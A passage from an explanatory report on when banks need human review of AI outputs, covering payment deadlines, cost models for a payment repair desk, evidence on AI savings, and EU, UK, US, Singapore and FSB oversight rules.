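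Banks had already run into this problem with sanctions checks. According to the regulation, screening every payment flagged a very large number, most of them wrongly, and banks rejected the flagged instant payments because they could not investigate them in time. The regulation therefore requires banks to check their customers against EU asset-freeze lists at least once a day, instead of screening each instant payment against those lists. Staff can then investigate a doubtful match without delaying a payment.

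Banks can also do some checks before the ten seconds begin. They must compare the recipient's name with the account number before the customer authorises the payment. For a paper order, the ten seconds start when the bank enters the order into its system, which it must do as soon as possible. For a scheduled payment, they start at the agreed time. These rules seem to leave some time for a person to check a model's reading of an order, but not once an ordinary electronic order has arrived.

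Most EU securities trades currently settle two business days after the trade. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2075* (2025) shortens this to one day from 11 October 2027 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). The preparatory steps also get earlier deadlines, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulations on amending RTS under CSDR* (2026). Societe Generale's *Regulatory T+1 Takes Effect in Europe in December 2026* (2026) gives 7 December 2026 as the date for the new rules on allocating and confirming trades, and says the EU's markets regulator had proposed requiring settlement instructions by 11:59 p.m. on the trading day. A person could approve a model's instructions by then, but a desk that closes at 5 p.m. could miss the deadline for late trades.

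US banks have much longer to file suspicious activity reports. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, requires a bank to report within 30 calendar days of first detecting the relevant facts, or within 60 if it needs time to identify a suspect. If a violation is still going on, the bank must also telephone the authorities immediately. For activity that continues, Federal Reserve guidance describes a 120-day timeline, counted from the previous report. A person can easily approve a model's draft within these limits, but the bank has to put urgent cases first in the review queue. If an alert already contains the relevant facts, three weeks in a queue could leave only nine days for the investigation.

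Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, a bank generally has ten business days to investigate an error a customer reports. It can take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the customer's account.

| Work | Time limit | Can a person approve it first? |
|---|---|---|
| EU instant payment in euros | 10 seconds | No, except before the clock starts |
| EU settlement instruction | End of the trading day, as proposed | Yes, with evening staff |
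| US suspicious activity report | 30 or 60 days | Yes |
| US report of an ongoing violation | Immediate telephone call | Only if staff see it at once |
| US electronic transfer dispute | 10 business days, or 45 days with provisional credit | Yes |

### Measured turnaround times

Good before-and-after measurements of whole processes at banks or insurers are scarce. Choi and Xie's study of accountants comes close. It associates generative AI use with closing the monthly books about 7.5 days sooner, a large difference, but it covers accounting work at small and mid-sized firms.

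Company claims are easier to find. Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for instalment payments, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had cut the time to resolve a customer's request from 11 minutes to under two, though the assistant may have handled easier requests than human staff did. Lloyds' figure for its fraud agents is only a count of cases, so it doesn't show whether customers got answers sooner.

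Published research on other kinds of work mostly measures time spent on a task. Bartolucci and Vivo cite a review that found productivity gains of 20–60% in randomised trials and 15–30% in field experiments. If a loan file spends most of its 22 days waiting, doing the hands-on work 30% faster might save only a few hours. To find out whether its customers benefit, a bank should record when each item arrives, when someone starts on it and when it is finished, including any later correction.

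### The case for delay

Some delay is useful because a payment that has not left the bank is much easier to stop. The Instant Payments Regulation states that payers may be unable to recover money sent through fraud or error. It also lets customers set a maximum for instant payments, and the bank must refuse any payment above that limit until the customer changes it. UK rules introduced in October 2024 allow banks to hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

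A hold can help even if no reviewer looks at the payment, because the customer may notice the mistake or a fraud team may receive a warning. But it has to last long enough for this to happen. In the earlier example of a misread template, the customer complained after three days. With a two-hour hold, only about 25 of the 300 wrong payments would still have been in the bank when the complaint arrived. A hold also delays correct payments, so it makes most sense for large payments to new recipients, where fraud is more likely and an error costs more.

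### Alternatives to approval in advance

**Provisional execution** lets an output take effect while the firm keeps the power to undo it. In a US dispute, for example, the customer quickly gets a provisional credit, which the bank can take back if the investigation finds no error. Provisional execution suits entries in the bank's own books, but not settled payments or sent emails. A firm can offset a mistaken trade with an opposite one, but only at the new market price.

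**Batch approval** lets a reviewer approve a group of similar outputs together. If 50 repairs come from one customer's template, checking the template once may reveal more than 50 separate reviews. But early items must wait for later ones. When 250 repairs arrive each hour, a batch of 50 takes 12 minutes to fill, so items wait about six minutes on average. The reviewer may also miss one unusual account number among 49 ordinary ones. Batch approval does not work for EU instant payments, because a bank that receives a package of orders must begin splitting it into individual payments immediately.

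**Review after the event** adds no delay. Staff might check a sample of the previous day's repairs, which could reveal a misread template before it causes a second day of wrong payments. This method works well for internal summaries and draft reports, which the firm can correct before anyone relies on them, but less well for settled payments.

When an action is irreversible and the deadline is too short for human review, a bank that doubts the AI's output can still refuse to act. For example, it can reject an instant payment, have someone examine the instruction afterwards, and ask the customer to send it again or use a slower type of transfer.

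## What does each design cost once errors are counted?

For each item, a firm pays for the model, the systems around it, the reviewer's time, and any losses from uncaught errors. Straight-through processing has no review cost, but the firm pays for every error. Full review costs the most in wages, and the firm still pays for the errors its reviewers miss.

### The cost of one item

The average cost per item is

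*m* + *F* / *N* + *r* × *c* + *e* × *L* × (1 − *s* × *d*),

where *m* is the cost of model use and *F* is the fixed cost, which the firm spreads over *N* items. People review a share *r* of the items at a cost of *c* each. The model's error rate is *e*, and an uncaught error costs *L* on average. The reviewed items contain a share *s* of all the errors, and reviewers detect a share *d* of those. Under STP, *r* and *s* are both 0, and under full review they are both 1. On the payment desk, selective review has an *r* of 0.2 and an *s* of 0.8.

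Model use is often the smallest part of the cost. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts the July 2026 price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, compared with $0.20 and $1.25 for an earlier, lighter model. If a repair took 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, GPT-5.5 would cost 3 cents a repair, or $300 a day for the desk, and the lighter model about $12 a day. But an agent that took 20 such steps for each repair would cost $6,000 a day with GPT-5.5, more than the desk spends on selective review.

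Fixed costs matter most at small volumes. In a McKinsey example, a conversational agent that onboards 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers raises the cost to only $15,000 to $20,000. At the midpoints of these ranges, each extra customer costs about $2 and the fixed cost is about $7,500 a year.

The comparison below leaves out model and fixed costs because they would be broadly similar under every design. The main exception is the filter for selective review, which the bank has to build, test and maintain.

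### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing an item costs *c*. It saves *L*, but only if the item is wrong and the reviewer notices. If the chance of an error is *p*, review pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*).

For the desk, the threshold is $2 / (0.7 × $150), or about 1.9%. Since 2% of all repairs are wrong, reviewing everything barely pays for itself. Each $2 review saves an average of $8.40 on flagged repairs, where 8% are wrong, and about 53 cents on the rest, where 0.5% are wrong.

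The rule applies to each item as well as to the average of a batch. If the confidence score is well calibrated, the desk should hold any repair that scores below about 0.981 for review. The Hansen Marine repair passed a threshold of 0.95 with a score of 0.97, but a 3% chance of error is high enough to justify a review.

The loss from an error also differs between items. If a mistake would cost the bank the full $18,400 of the Hansen payment, review is worth its cost whenever the chance of error exceeds about 1 in 6,400. Showing that a score is accurate at that level would take an enormous record of past repairs. This is a good reason to hold large payments under a fixed rule, whatever the model's confidence.

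### A day at the payment desk

| | STP | Full review | Selective review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | $0 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Errors nobody catches | 200 | 60 | 88 |
| Loss from those errors | $30,000 | $9,000 | $13,200 |
| Total per day | $30,000 | $29,000 | $17,200 |

Full review costs $20,000 and avoids $21,000 of losses, so it is only $1,000 cheaper than STP. Selective review misses 28 more errors than full review, which adds $4,200 in losses, but it saves $16,000 in reviewers' time.

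The $2 cost per review assumes that reviewers are never idle. With 15 reviewers, the average wait is half a minute, but the desk pays for 120 hours to get 100 hours of work. This raises the cost of selective review to $18,000.

### What changes the ranking

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | STP | Full review | Selective review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $29,000 | $17,200 |
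| Reviewers detect 40% of errors | $30,000 | $38,000 | $24,400 |
| The model is wrong 0.5% of the time | $7,500 | $22,250 | $7,300 |
| An uncaught error costs $1,500 | $300,000 | $110,000 | $136,000 |
| Reviewers wrongly change 1% of correct repairs | $30,000 | $43,700 | $19,960 |
| The filter is no better than chance | $30,000 | $29,000 | $29,800 |

The experiments on reviewers suggest that a 40% detection rate is plausible for the harder errors. At that rate, full review costs $8,000 a day more than no review. Selective review still saves money because the 8% error rate in the flagged pile is well above the new threshold of 3.3%.

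A better model weakens the case for any review. If the error rate is 0.5% and the filter works as well as before, only 2% of the flagged repairs are wrong, and selective review costs just $200 a day less than STP. If the detection rate then fell from 70% to 66%, which could easily happen when errors are rarer, STP would be the cheapest design.

Full review becomes cheaper than selective review once the average loss per error exceeds about $571, because even the repairs that passed the filter are then worth a $2 check. A bank could therefore reasonably use different designs for payroll files and supplier refunds.

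If reviewers wrongly changed only seven of the 9,800 correct repairs each day, the losses would eliminate full review's $1,000 advantage over STP.

### McKinsey's figures for banking agents

McKinsey estimates that when an agent performs a customer service task in banking, human oversight often accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs and tokens for 20% to 25%. For customer onboarding, it expects risk and functional experts to review 10% to 20% of the agent's runs. People may therefore be the largest running cost even when most runs go ahead without review. McKinsey advises firms to reduce exceptions and simplify reviews before saving on tokens.

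McKinsey also gives the example of opening a bank account for a customer, which takes five to seven agents, several conventional systems, and two to four human oversight teams. The total cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to about $10–30.

These figures are a consultancy's unaudited estimates and illustrations. McKinsey describes the account-opening example as illustrative and bases it on "standard benchmarks". It also advises companies on such projects. Other publications repeat the oversight figure, which can make it look better supported than it is. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, uses it to argue that too much human approval can undo the savings from automation. The argument is sound, but it relies on the same McKinsey estimate.

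McKinsey's breakdown of running costs also leaves out the cost of errors. Under selective review, the desk each day spends $4,000 on reviewers and loses $13,200 to errors nobody catches. A manager who looked only at running costs would try to cut spending on reviewers.

Reviewing only a sample of outputs can raise total cost. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* describes an October 2026 McKinsey report that lists several measures, including sampling, that together could cut an agent's costs by more than half. If the desk reviewed a random 20% of repairs, its review bill would fall by 80%, but its total cost would rise from $29,000 to $29,800. McKinsey cautions that in regulated work, checking less often is a decision about compliance and risk as well as efficiency.

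According to the same report, 60% of the cost of an agent's task comes from refining answers rather than producing the first one. A budget that assumes one model call per item could therefore be much too low.

### Evidence that banks save money

The claim that AI agents can halve manual work in transaction monitoring, where banks look for signs of money laundering, comes from another McKinsey report of October 2026. According to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, McKinsey thinks banks could reduce the human effort in investigations by 30% to 50%, and it has seen human processing time at banks fall by more than 40%. Halving the work is the top of the projected range, although the observed figure is not far below it.

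Checking the agents' work uses up some of the saving. McKinsey notes that 30% to 50% of an agent network may need to work on quality assurance and traceability. At the upper end, a bank would run one checking agent for every agent that investigates. McKinsey also found that the agents' reports were more complete than analysts' reports when measured against a checklist. But a complete report can still be wrong, for example if every section describes the wrong person with the same name.

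McKinsey estimates a reduction of 30% to 70% for know-your-customer checks, in which a bank verifies its customers' identities. According to CafeF's *McKinsey* (in Vietnamese), this refers to average handling time, not staff numbers or customer waiting time. McKinsey's reported results come mainly from its own projects at European banks in 2025 and 2026. Banks often assign 10% to 15% of their employees to these checks and anti-money-laundering work. Even if the reduction applied to all of that work, it would free only about 3% to 10% of a bank's total staff time.

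To benefit from the time AI saves, a bank also has to employ fewer people or give its staff other useful work. If ten investigators each save an hour a day, the wage bill stays the same until the bank employs fewer of them. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* puts the productivity gain from AI that only assists investigators at 15% to 20%, but says such tools often bring no bottom-line benefit at scale.

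Targets can also be mistaken for results. Infobae's *Los bancos reducen el trabajo manual con agentes de IA* (2026) describes a US bank that cut manual work by 40% to 50% in one type of review. In the same project, shortening approval cycles by 25% is still a goal.

Santander aims to generate more than €1 billion in "business value" from AI between 2026 and 2028, and it reported €35 million for the first quarter of 2026. The total had reached €194 million by the end of September, according to *Τράπεζες* (2026) in the Greek outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, which cites CNBC. That is about €1,050 for each of the bank's 185,000 employees. Business value combines extra revenue with lower costs, so the total can't be read as a saving. Santander's finance chief, José García Cantera, told CNBC it was hard to say exactly how much of the bank's results was due to AI.

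BNY, a US bank with a large payments business, is a close real-world parallel to the payment desk. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* describes agents there that identify problems with stuck payments in minutes instead of hours. The bank has been careful about claiming more than this gain in speed. Its workforce fell from about 53,400 in 2023 to 48,100, but its finance chief, Dermot McDonogh, said in January 2026 that this was "not really anything to do with AI yet" (Picker and Shah, 2026, *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps*). BNY's *Annual Report 2025* describes its AI platform as having "unlocked capacity". Expenses still rose 3% that year, while revenue rose 8%. These figures fit a bank that uses AI to handle more business with the same staff, but they also fit many other explanations.

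Barclays announced in October 2026 that it would cut 5,000 jobs, about 5% of its workforce, as it adopted more AI (Cameron, *AI is coming for bankers*, 2026). It expects £1.1 billion of gross efficiency savings next year. That is £220,000 per job cut, so the total almost certainly includes other savings. Gross savings also normally exclude what a company spends to achieve them. The Greek outlet Newmoney attributes the cuts only partly to AI, and also to wider restructuring (*Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στις τράπεζες*, 2026).

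US banks' combined non-interest expenses rose 7.7% from a year earlier to $163.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to FDIC figures in Shah's *FDIC-Insured Banks' Q3 Earnings Grow Y/Y, Asset Quality Holds Steady*. The increase came mainly from higher pay and other operating costs. Revenue rose by almost the same percentage. Costs might have risen faster without AI, so these figures don't disprove the banks' claims of savings, but any savings are too small or too recent to stand out in the industry's totals.

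Surveys show a similar gap between individual productivity and profits. The Tribune's *AI could reshape banking economics as early adopters see nearly 3x returns* reports that 80% of respondents to a 2026 McKinsey survey saw individual productivity gains, but only 6% attributed a significant share of their operating profit to AI. McKinsey also found an average payback of about ten months across 52 uses of agents in banking. The short payback and the limited effect on profit could both be real if the successful projects are still small. The results could also differ because project teams choose which benefits to count, whereas operating profit includes all operating revenue and costs. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, see no clear way to measure the return on these investments and advise taking banks' claims of AI adoption with "a pinch of salt".

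Even if banks' savings last, McKinsey expects competition to pass most of the benefit on to customers over time, according to Computer Weekly's *Banks’ AI cost-cutting benefits won’t last, will ‘erode’ profits*.

There is reasonably good evidence that agents reduce the time people spend on particular tasks, though much of it comes from McKinsey, and only weak evidence that they reduce a bank's total costs. None of these figures subtracts the losses from the agents' uncaught errors, so they don't show which design is cheapest.

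### What the averages hide

**Rare large losses.** Suppose that 99,999 of every 100,000 uncaught errors cost $50 each and the remaining one costs $10 million. The average loss is still about $150. Under STP, the desk makes 200 errors a day, so it would expect the $10 million loss about once every 500 working days. It would have a 61% chance of getting through a year of 250 working days without one. After such a year, it would estimate the average loss at $50 and set the threshold for review at 5.7% instead of 1.9%.

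Such losses also happen when people are in control. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon and instead sent almost $900 million of its own money. Three people had approved the payment. Some lenders refused to return the money, and the bank won its case only on appeal, two years later.

The $150 per error covers only the bank's losses. A supplier paid a week late may miss its own payroll, and the bank may never pay for that. If each error also cost the bank's customers $450, selective review would still be cheapest for the bank, but full review would be slightly cheaper for the bank and its customers together, at $56,000 a day compared with $56,800.

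**Fines.** A fine often depends on whether the bank's controls were adequate, so it does not rise steadily with the number of errors. A 1% annual chance of a $50 million fine would add $2,000 to the desk's expected cost per working day. If full review halved that chance, it would save $1,000 a day. That equals its whole advantage over STP in the basic example, but it is not nearly enough to make full review cheaper than selective review.

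Newmoney asks how younger bank employees will gain experience once AI takes over the routine work that used to train them. Any loss of skill would eventually lower the desk's detection rate. If that rate fell from 70% to 40%, selective review would cost $7,200 more a day. The bank could therefore spend up to $7,200 a day to prevent the decline, either by training staff or by having reviewers repair some payments by hand.

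**Errors that occur together.** The formula counts each error separately, so catching one saves $150. When one fault affects many payments, catching a single error can save much more. In the earlier example of a misread template, the desk sent 100 wrong payments a day for three days, which would cost $45,000 at the average loss.

Now suppose that all 100 passed the filter and that reviewers also checked a random 5% of the 8,000 released repairs before they went out. This would cost $800 a day, or about $590 after subtracting the savings from the ordinary errors it caught. With a 70% detection rate, the reviewers would have a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 100 on the first day. If the bank then fixed the template overnight, it would avoid the remaining 200 wrong payments, which would have cost it $30,000. The check would therefore pay for itself if such a fault appeared more often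 than about once every 49 working days, even though a typical released repair is not worth reviewing on its own.

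## When do law and supervisors require a person?

Few rules require a person to approve an AI output before it takes effect. The main binding limits concern important decisions about individuals, such as refusing a consumer loan, and often require only that a person reconsider the decision if the customer asks. These limits rarely apply when a bank's model repairs company payments with no manual step, although the bank's supervisor may still expect controls.

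Breaking a binding law can lead to fines, compensation claims and court orders. Supervisory guidance sets out what regulators expect to find when they examine a bank, and a bank that ignores it risks criticism but not a fine for that alone. Voluntary practice, such as an industry framework, has no legal force, though a court or regulator may consider it when judging whether a bank took enough care.

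### EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them if it is based solely on automated processing. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

A firm may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A lender that meets these conditions can therefore refuse loans by STP, as long as someone will reconsider a refusal on request.

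Review on request takes much less staff time than approval in advance. Suppose a lender refuses 300 applicants a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing every refusal would take 100 staff hours, but if 3% of those applicants asked for a review, it would take three. However, review on request corrects only the errors that customers contest. If 15 of the 300 refusals were wrong and a third of those applicants asked for a review, the other ten wrong refusals would stand. Participants in the FCA's experiment missed some wrong credit decisions even though the researchers paid them for correct answers, and a real applicant may try another lender instead of asking for a review.

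The contract exception is also limited to automation that is "necessary" for the contract. European data protection authorities say in their 2018 guidelines that automation fails this test if the firm could reach the same goal less intrusively. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could qualify for the exception even if a person could have made it.

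### When a score counts as the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited lenders' ability to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

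The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's legal protection, because SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision and the lender might not know how the score was produced.

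The judgment gives no percentage at which a lender starts to draw strongly on a score. A loan officer who refuses 297 of 300 low-scoring applicants may be copying the score, or may have examined every file and found the score nearly always right. A high agreement rate, like a low override rate, is consistent with both explanations. The lender would have better evidence of independent review if officers recorded their own reasons and caught test files in which the score contradicted the applicant's documents.

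The same problem could arise with generative AI, because a model-written credit memo that recommends declining an application can influence an officer as much as a score does. The court ruled on a probability value, so applying its judgment to a written recommendation is an inference, but a fairly natural one, particularly if another company supplies the memo and the lender cannot tell how the model reached its conclusion.

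Consumer credit law goes further than Article 22 because it also covers decisions that a person makes with automated help. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive requires member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can obtain an explanation, give their own view and ask for a review of the assessment and the decision, even if a loan officer signed off on it. The directive generally covers loans of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages, and national law sets the details.

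### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act (2024) classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Systems used for company loans and payment repairs do not fall into this class.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires a lender that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

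Neither article requires a person to approve each credit decision. The Act does require two people to confirm some biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. Because it has no such requirement for credit, a lender could probably meet the oversight duty with human-on-the-loop control, but Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to the lender's refusals.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose. A model that copies a salary from a payslip into a form may qualify for an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks. If the lender uses the same model to assess whether the applicant can afford the loan, the system is probably high-risk, because the exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

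Under the original Act, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Many older summaries give the 2026 date.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has relaxed its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. A lender no longer has to show that an automated refusal is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

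The lender must still tell applicants about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. UK and EU lenders can therefore end up with similar workflows, in which software refuses the loan and a person reviews the refusal on request, but the EU lender must first fit its decision into one of the exceptions.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. To judge this, firms must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

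### What makes a person's involvement count

Regulators describe meaningful human involvement in similar ways. The European authorities' 2018 guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Under California's test for automated decisions, with compliance due from January 2027, reviewers must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

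In its June 2026 draft guidance, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, describes oversight as meaningful when people have sufficient incentive, as well as ability and authority, to intervene. It suggests performance measures that reward the quality of reviewers' decisions. But the bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had little effect, so incentives alone may not be enough.

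An officer with the formal power to overrule a model can still have little real authority, for example if a refusal takes one click but an approval against the model's advice needs a manager's signature. An officer who receives only the model's memo also lacks information, because the memo may omit a fact that would change the decision. Competence matters too, as Choi and Xie's findings on junior accountants suggest.

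None of these texts sets a minimum review time, but an officer who signs 100 refusals in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. If a careful reading takes 20 minutes, the lender's records would be evidence that nobody read them carefully.

Courts can examine whether a claimed human review was meaningful. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. The same GDPR test applies to banks.

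### The United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. California's rules come closest because they cover lending decisions, but they exempt personal data that a federal financial privacy law covers. Much bank lending therefore falls outside them.

Federal bank regulators have long relied on guidance about model risk, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. The main document, SR 11-7, dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the FDIC issued the same text. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as risk-based.

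The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must now sort out many of the problems themselves. Regulators' general expectations about risk management and governance still apply to banks' use of these tools, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

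The guidance does not cover the language model that repairs the Hansen Marine instruction on the payment desk. But the desk may also use a conventional statistical classifier to score each repair and determine which ones a person sees. That classifier could well count as a model under the guidance, so the bank might have to validate it more formally than the language model whose errors it is meant to catch.

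Even where the guidance applies, regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they will if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*. The regulators also plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, which could lead to more specific guidance.

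The US Treasury published a voluntary AI risk framework for financial firms in February 2026. It contains 230 control objectives, according to Hopper's blog post *Regulators Across the Globe Aligning on AI Policy*, which also promotes Hopper's book. Hopper thinks all of them address how much an AI system should do on its own. That is a narrow reading, since the framework also covers areas such as data and security. Hopper also sees a shared boundary between the Treasury's framework and Singapore's SAFR, but both are voluntary, so they are weak evidence that regulators have agreed on a boundary.

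Hopper's own, more specific advice is to rate each workflow by how much harm a failure would do, how often one could occur and whether the firm could reverse it in time. Routine low-value transfers would then go out automatically, with a sample checked later, while material payments would always go to a person. Hopper applies maker-checker to agents too, so a system that processes a payment cannot also approve and release it. A bank that let its repair model release payments would break that rule, although no US regulation appears to specifically forbid it.

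### Singapore

MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. MAS guidelines are not law, and breaching them is not an offence, but how well a firm follows them can affect how MAS assesses the firm's risk.

Controls, including human oversight, should be proportionate to a firm's risk exposure, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Basic policies are enough when poor performance is unlikely to cause material harm. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* gives the examples of proofreading emails and summarising internal meeting notes. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls. Firms also have to consider a system's autonomy, so a model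 that releases a payment repair could need different controls from one that only drafts it, even if both are equally accurate.

A firm should assess the whole workflow as well as each item. In payment repair, for example, one wrong repair is hardly material for a bank, but one misread template can affect hundreds of payments.

The guidelines take effect in two phases. From 7 October 2027, firms must have board oversight, an inventory of their AI uses and a way to assess the risk of each. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* places human oversight in the second phase, along with testing, explainability and cybersecurity, and firms have until 7 October 2028 to meet those expectations. A bank could classify a use as high-risk a year before the guidelines expect all the matching controls, though its other legal duties apply in the meantime.

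Firms can draw on a handbook with case studies that MAS developed with 24 financial firms and other organisations and published in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The guidelines already cover agents, but MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance agents need.

### The Financial Stability Board

The FSB published its final *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* on 15 October 2026. The practices do not bind banks, but the law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervisors, partly because they consolidate what major regulators already expect (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). Banks seem to expect this too. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked that regulators not turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive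 rules.

The June draft lists six common forms of human oversight, but its terms do not exactly match the definitions above. For example, it describes a system that alerts a person when confidence is low as "human-on-the-loop", although this could be selective review if the output is held until the person reviews it.

| Form in the FSB's draft | What people do | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Human-in-the-loop control |
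| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Human-on-the-loop control or selective review |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from AI that monitors other systems | Human-on-the-loop control with automated monitoring |
| Human-in-command | Set the system's limits and degree of autonomy | STP within limits |
| Kill switch | Stop or restrict the system | Part of human-on-the-loop control |
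| Contestability | Reconsider an output when a customer appeals | STP with review on request |

Only the first of these requires a person to approve every output. The draft suggests it for work where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. This assumes that human review improves accuracy, which Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis gives reason to doubt.

For agents that carry out transactions, the draft's examples include human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value. Another is to deny agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute each payment. On the payment desk, a value limit would lead to selective review, while the access restriction would rule out STP.

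The draft also tells firms to check whether oversight works. They should investigate people who always approve an agent's recommendations, and patterns of overrides that suggest a broader problem with the agent. The draft recommends that the staff who monitor a system after launch be different from those who built it.

The final version is firmer about agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it says that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. The draft had already mentioned approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original scope. The main change is that the final version clearly recommends what the draft listed as steps that some firms take.

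InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) links the intensity of oversight to a system's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. The June draft contained the same five factors, and the final report leaves each firm to turn them into triggers. An amount limit alone could miss most of the payment desk's errors, so it would need to be combined with triggers based on the chance of an error, such as a new beneficiary or a low confidence score.

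The FSB also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it warns instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB adds that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. The new wording is an improvement. A manager can reasonably give an employee more freedom after a year of good work, because the employee will probably behave much the same next month. An agent's good record is less reassuring if its supplier has just updated the model. Some staff controls still apply to agents, such as separate logins and limits on what each user may do.

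It may not be practical for a person to approve every step an agent takes. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports the board's draft warning that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them. The draft suggests that another AI agent may have to help monitor those steps. But the second agent may miss the same mistakes as the first.

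One bank in the FSB's case studies avoids this problem by having people approve rules instead of transactions. An agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud, and analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped develop or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The system also helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, although that figure does not isolate the system's effect. A payment desk could similarly have a person approve the model's reading of each customer's template, but one careless approval would then affect every payment on that template.

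### Payment repair, loan refusal and internal summaries

The table applies these rules to three uses.

| | Company payment repair | Consumer loan refusal | Internal meeting summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | No general duty to involve a person | Solely automated refusal only under an exception, usually with human review on request | No general duty |
| UK law | No general duty | Automated refusal allowed with safeguards, including human review on request | No general duty |
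| US federal rules | General risk management expectations | No general duty to involve a person, though the lender must give reasons | General risk management expectations |
| Singapore guidelines | Controls in proportion to risk | Stricter controls | Basic policies |
| FSB practices | Risk-based approval triggers if an agent acts | More intensive oversight | Light oversight |

**Payment repair.** The Hansen Marine payment comes from a company, so Article 22 does not protect the sender. Even for an individual customer, filling in a missing bank code would rarely count as a decision with significant effects, though blocking their account or repeatedly refusing their payments might. A bank may therefore release repaired payments by STP in all these jurisdictions, as long as it can show its supervisor that the controls suit the risk. For EU instant payments, a person would have almost no time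 to review a repair once the ten seconds have started.

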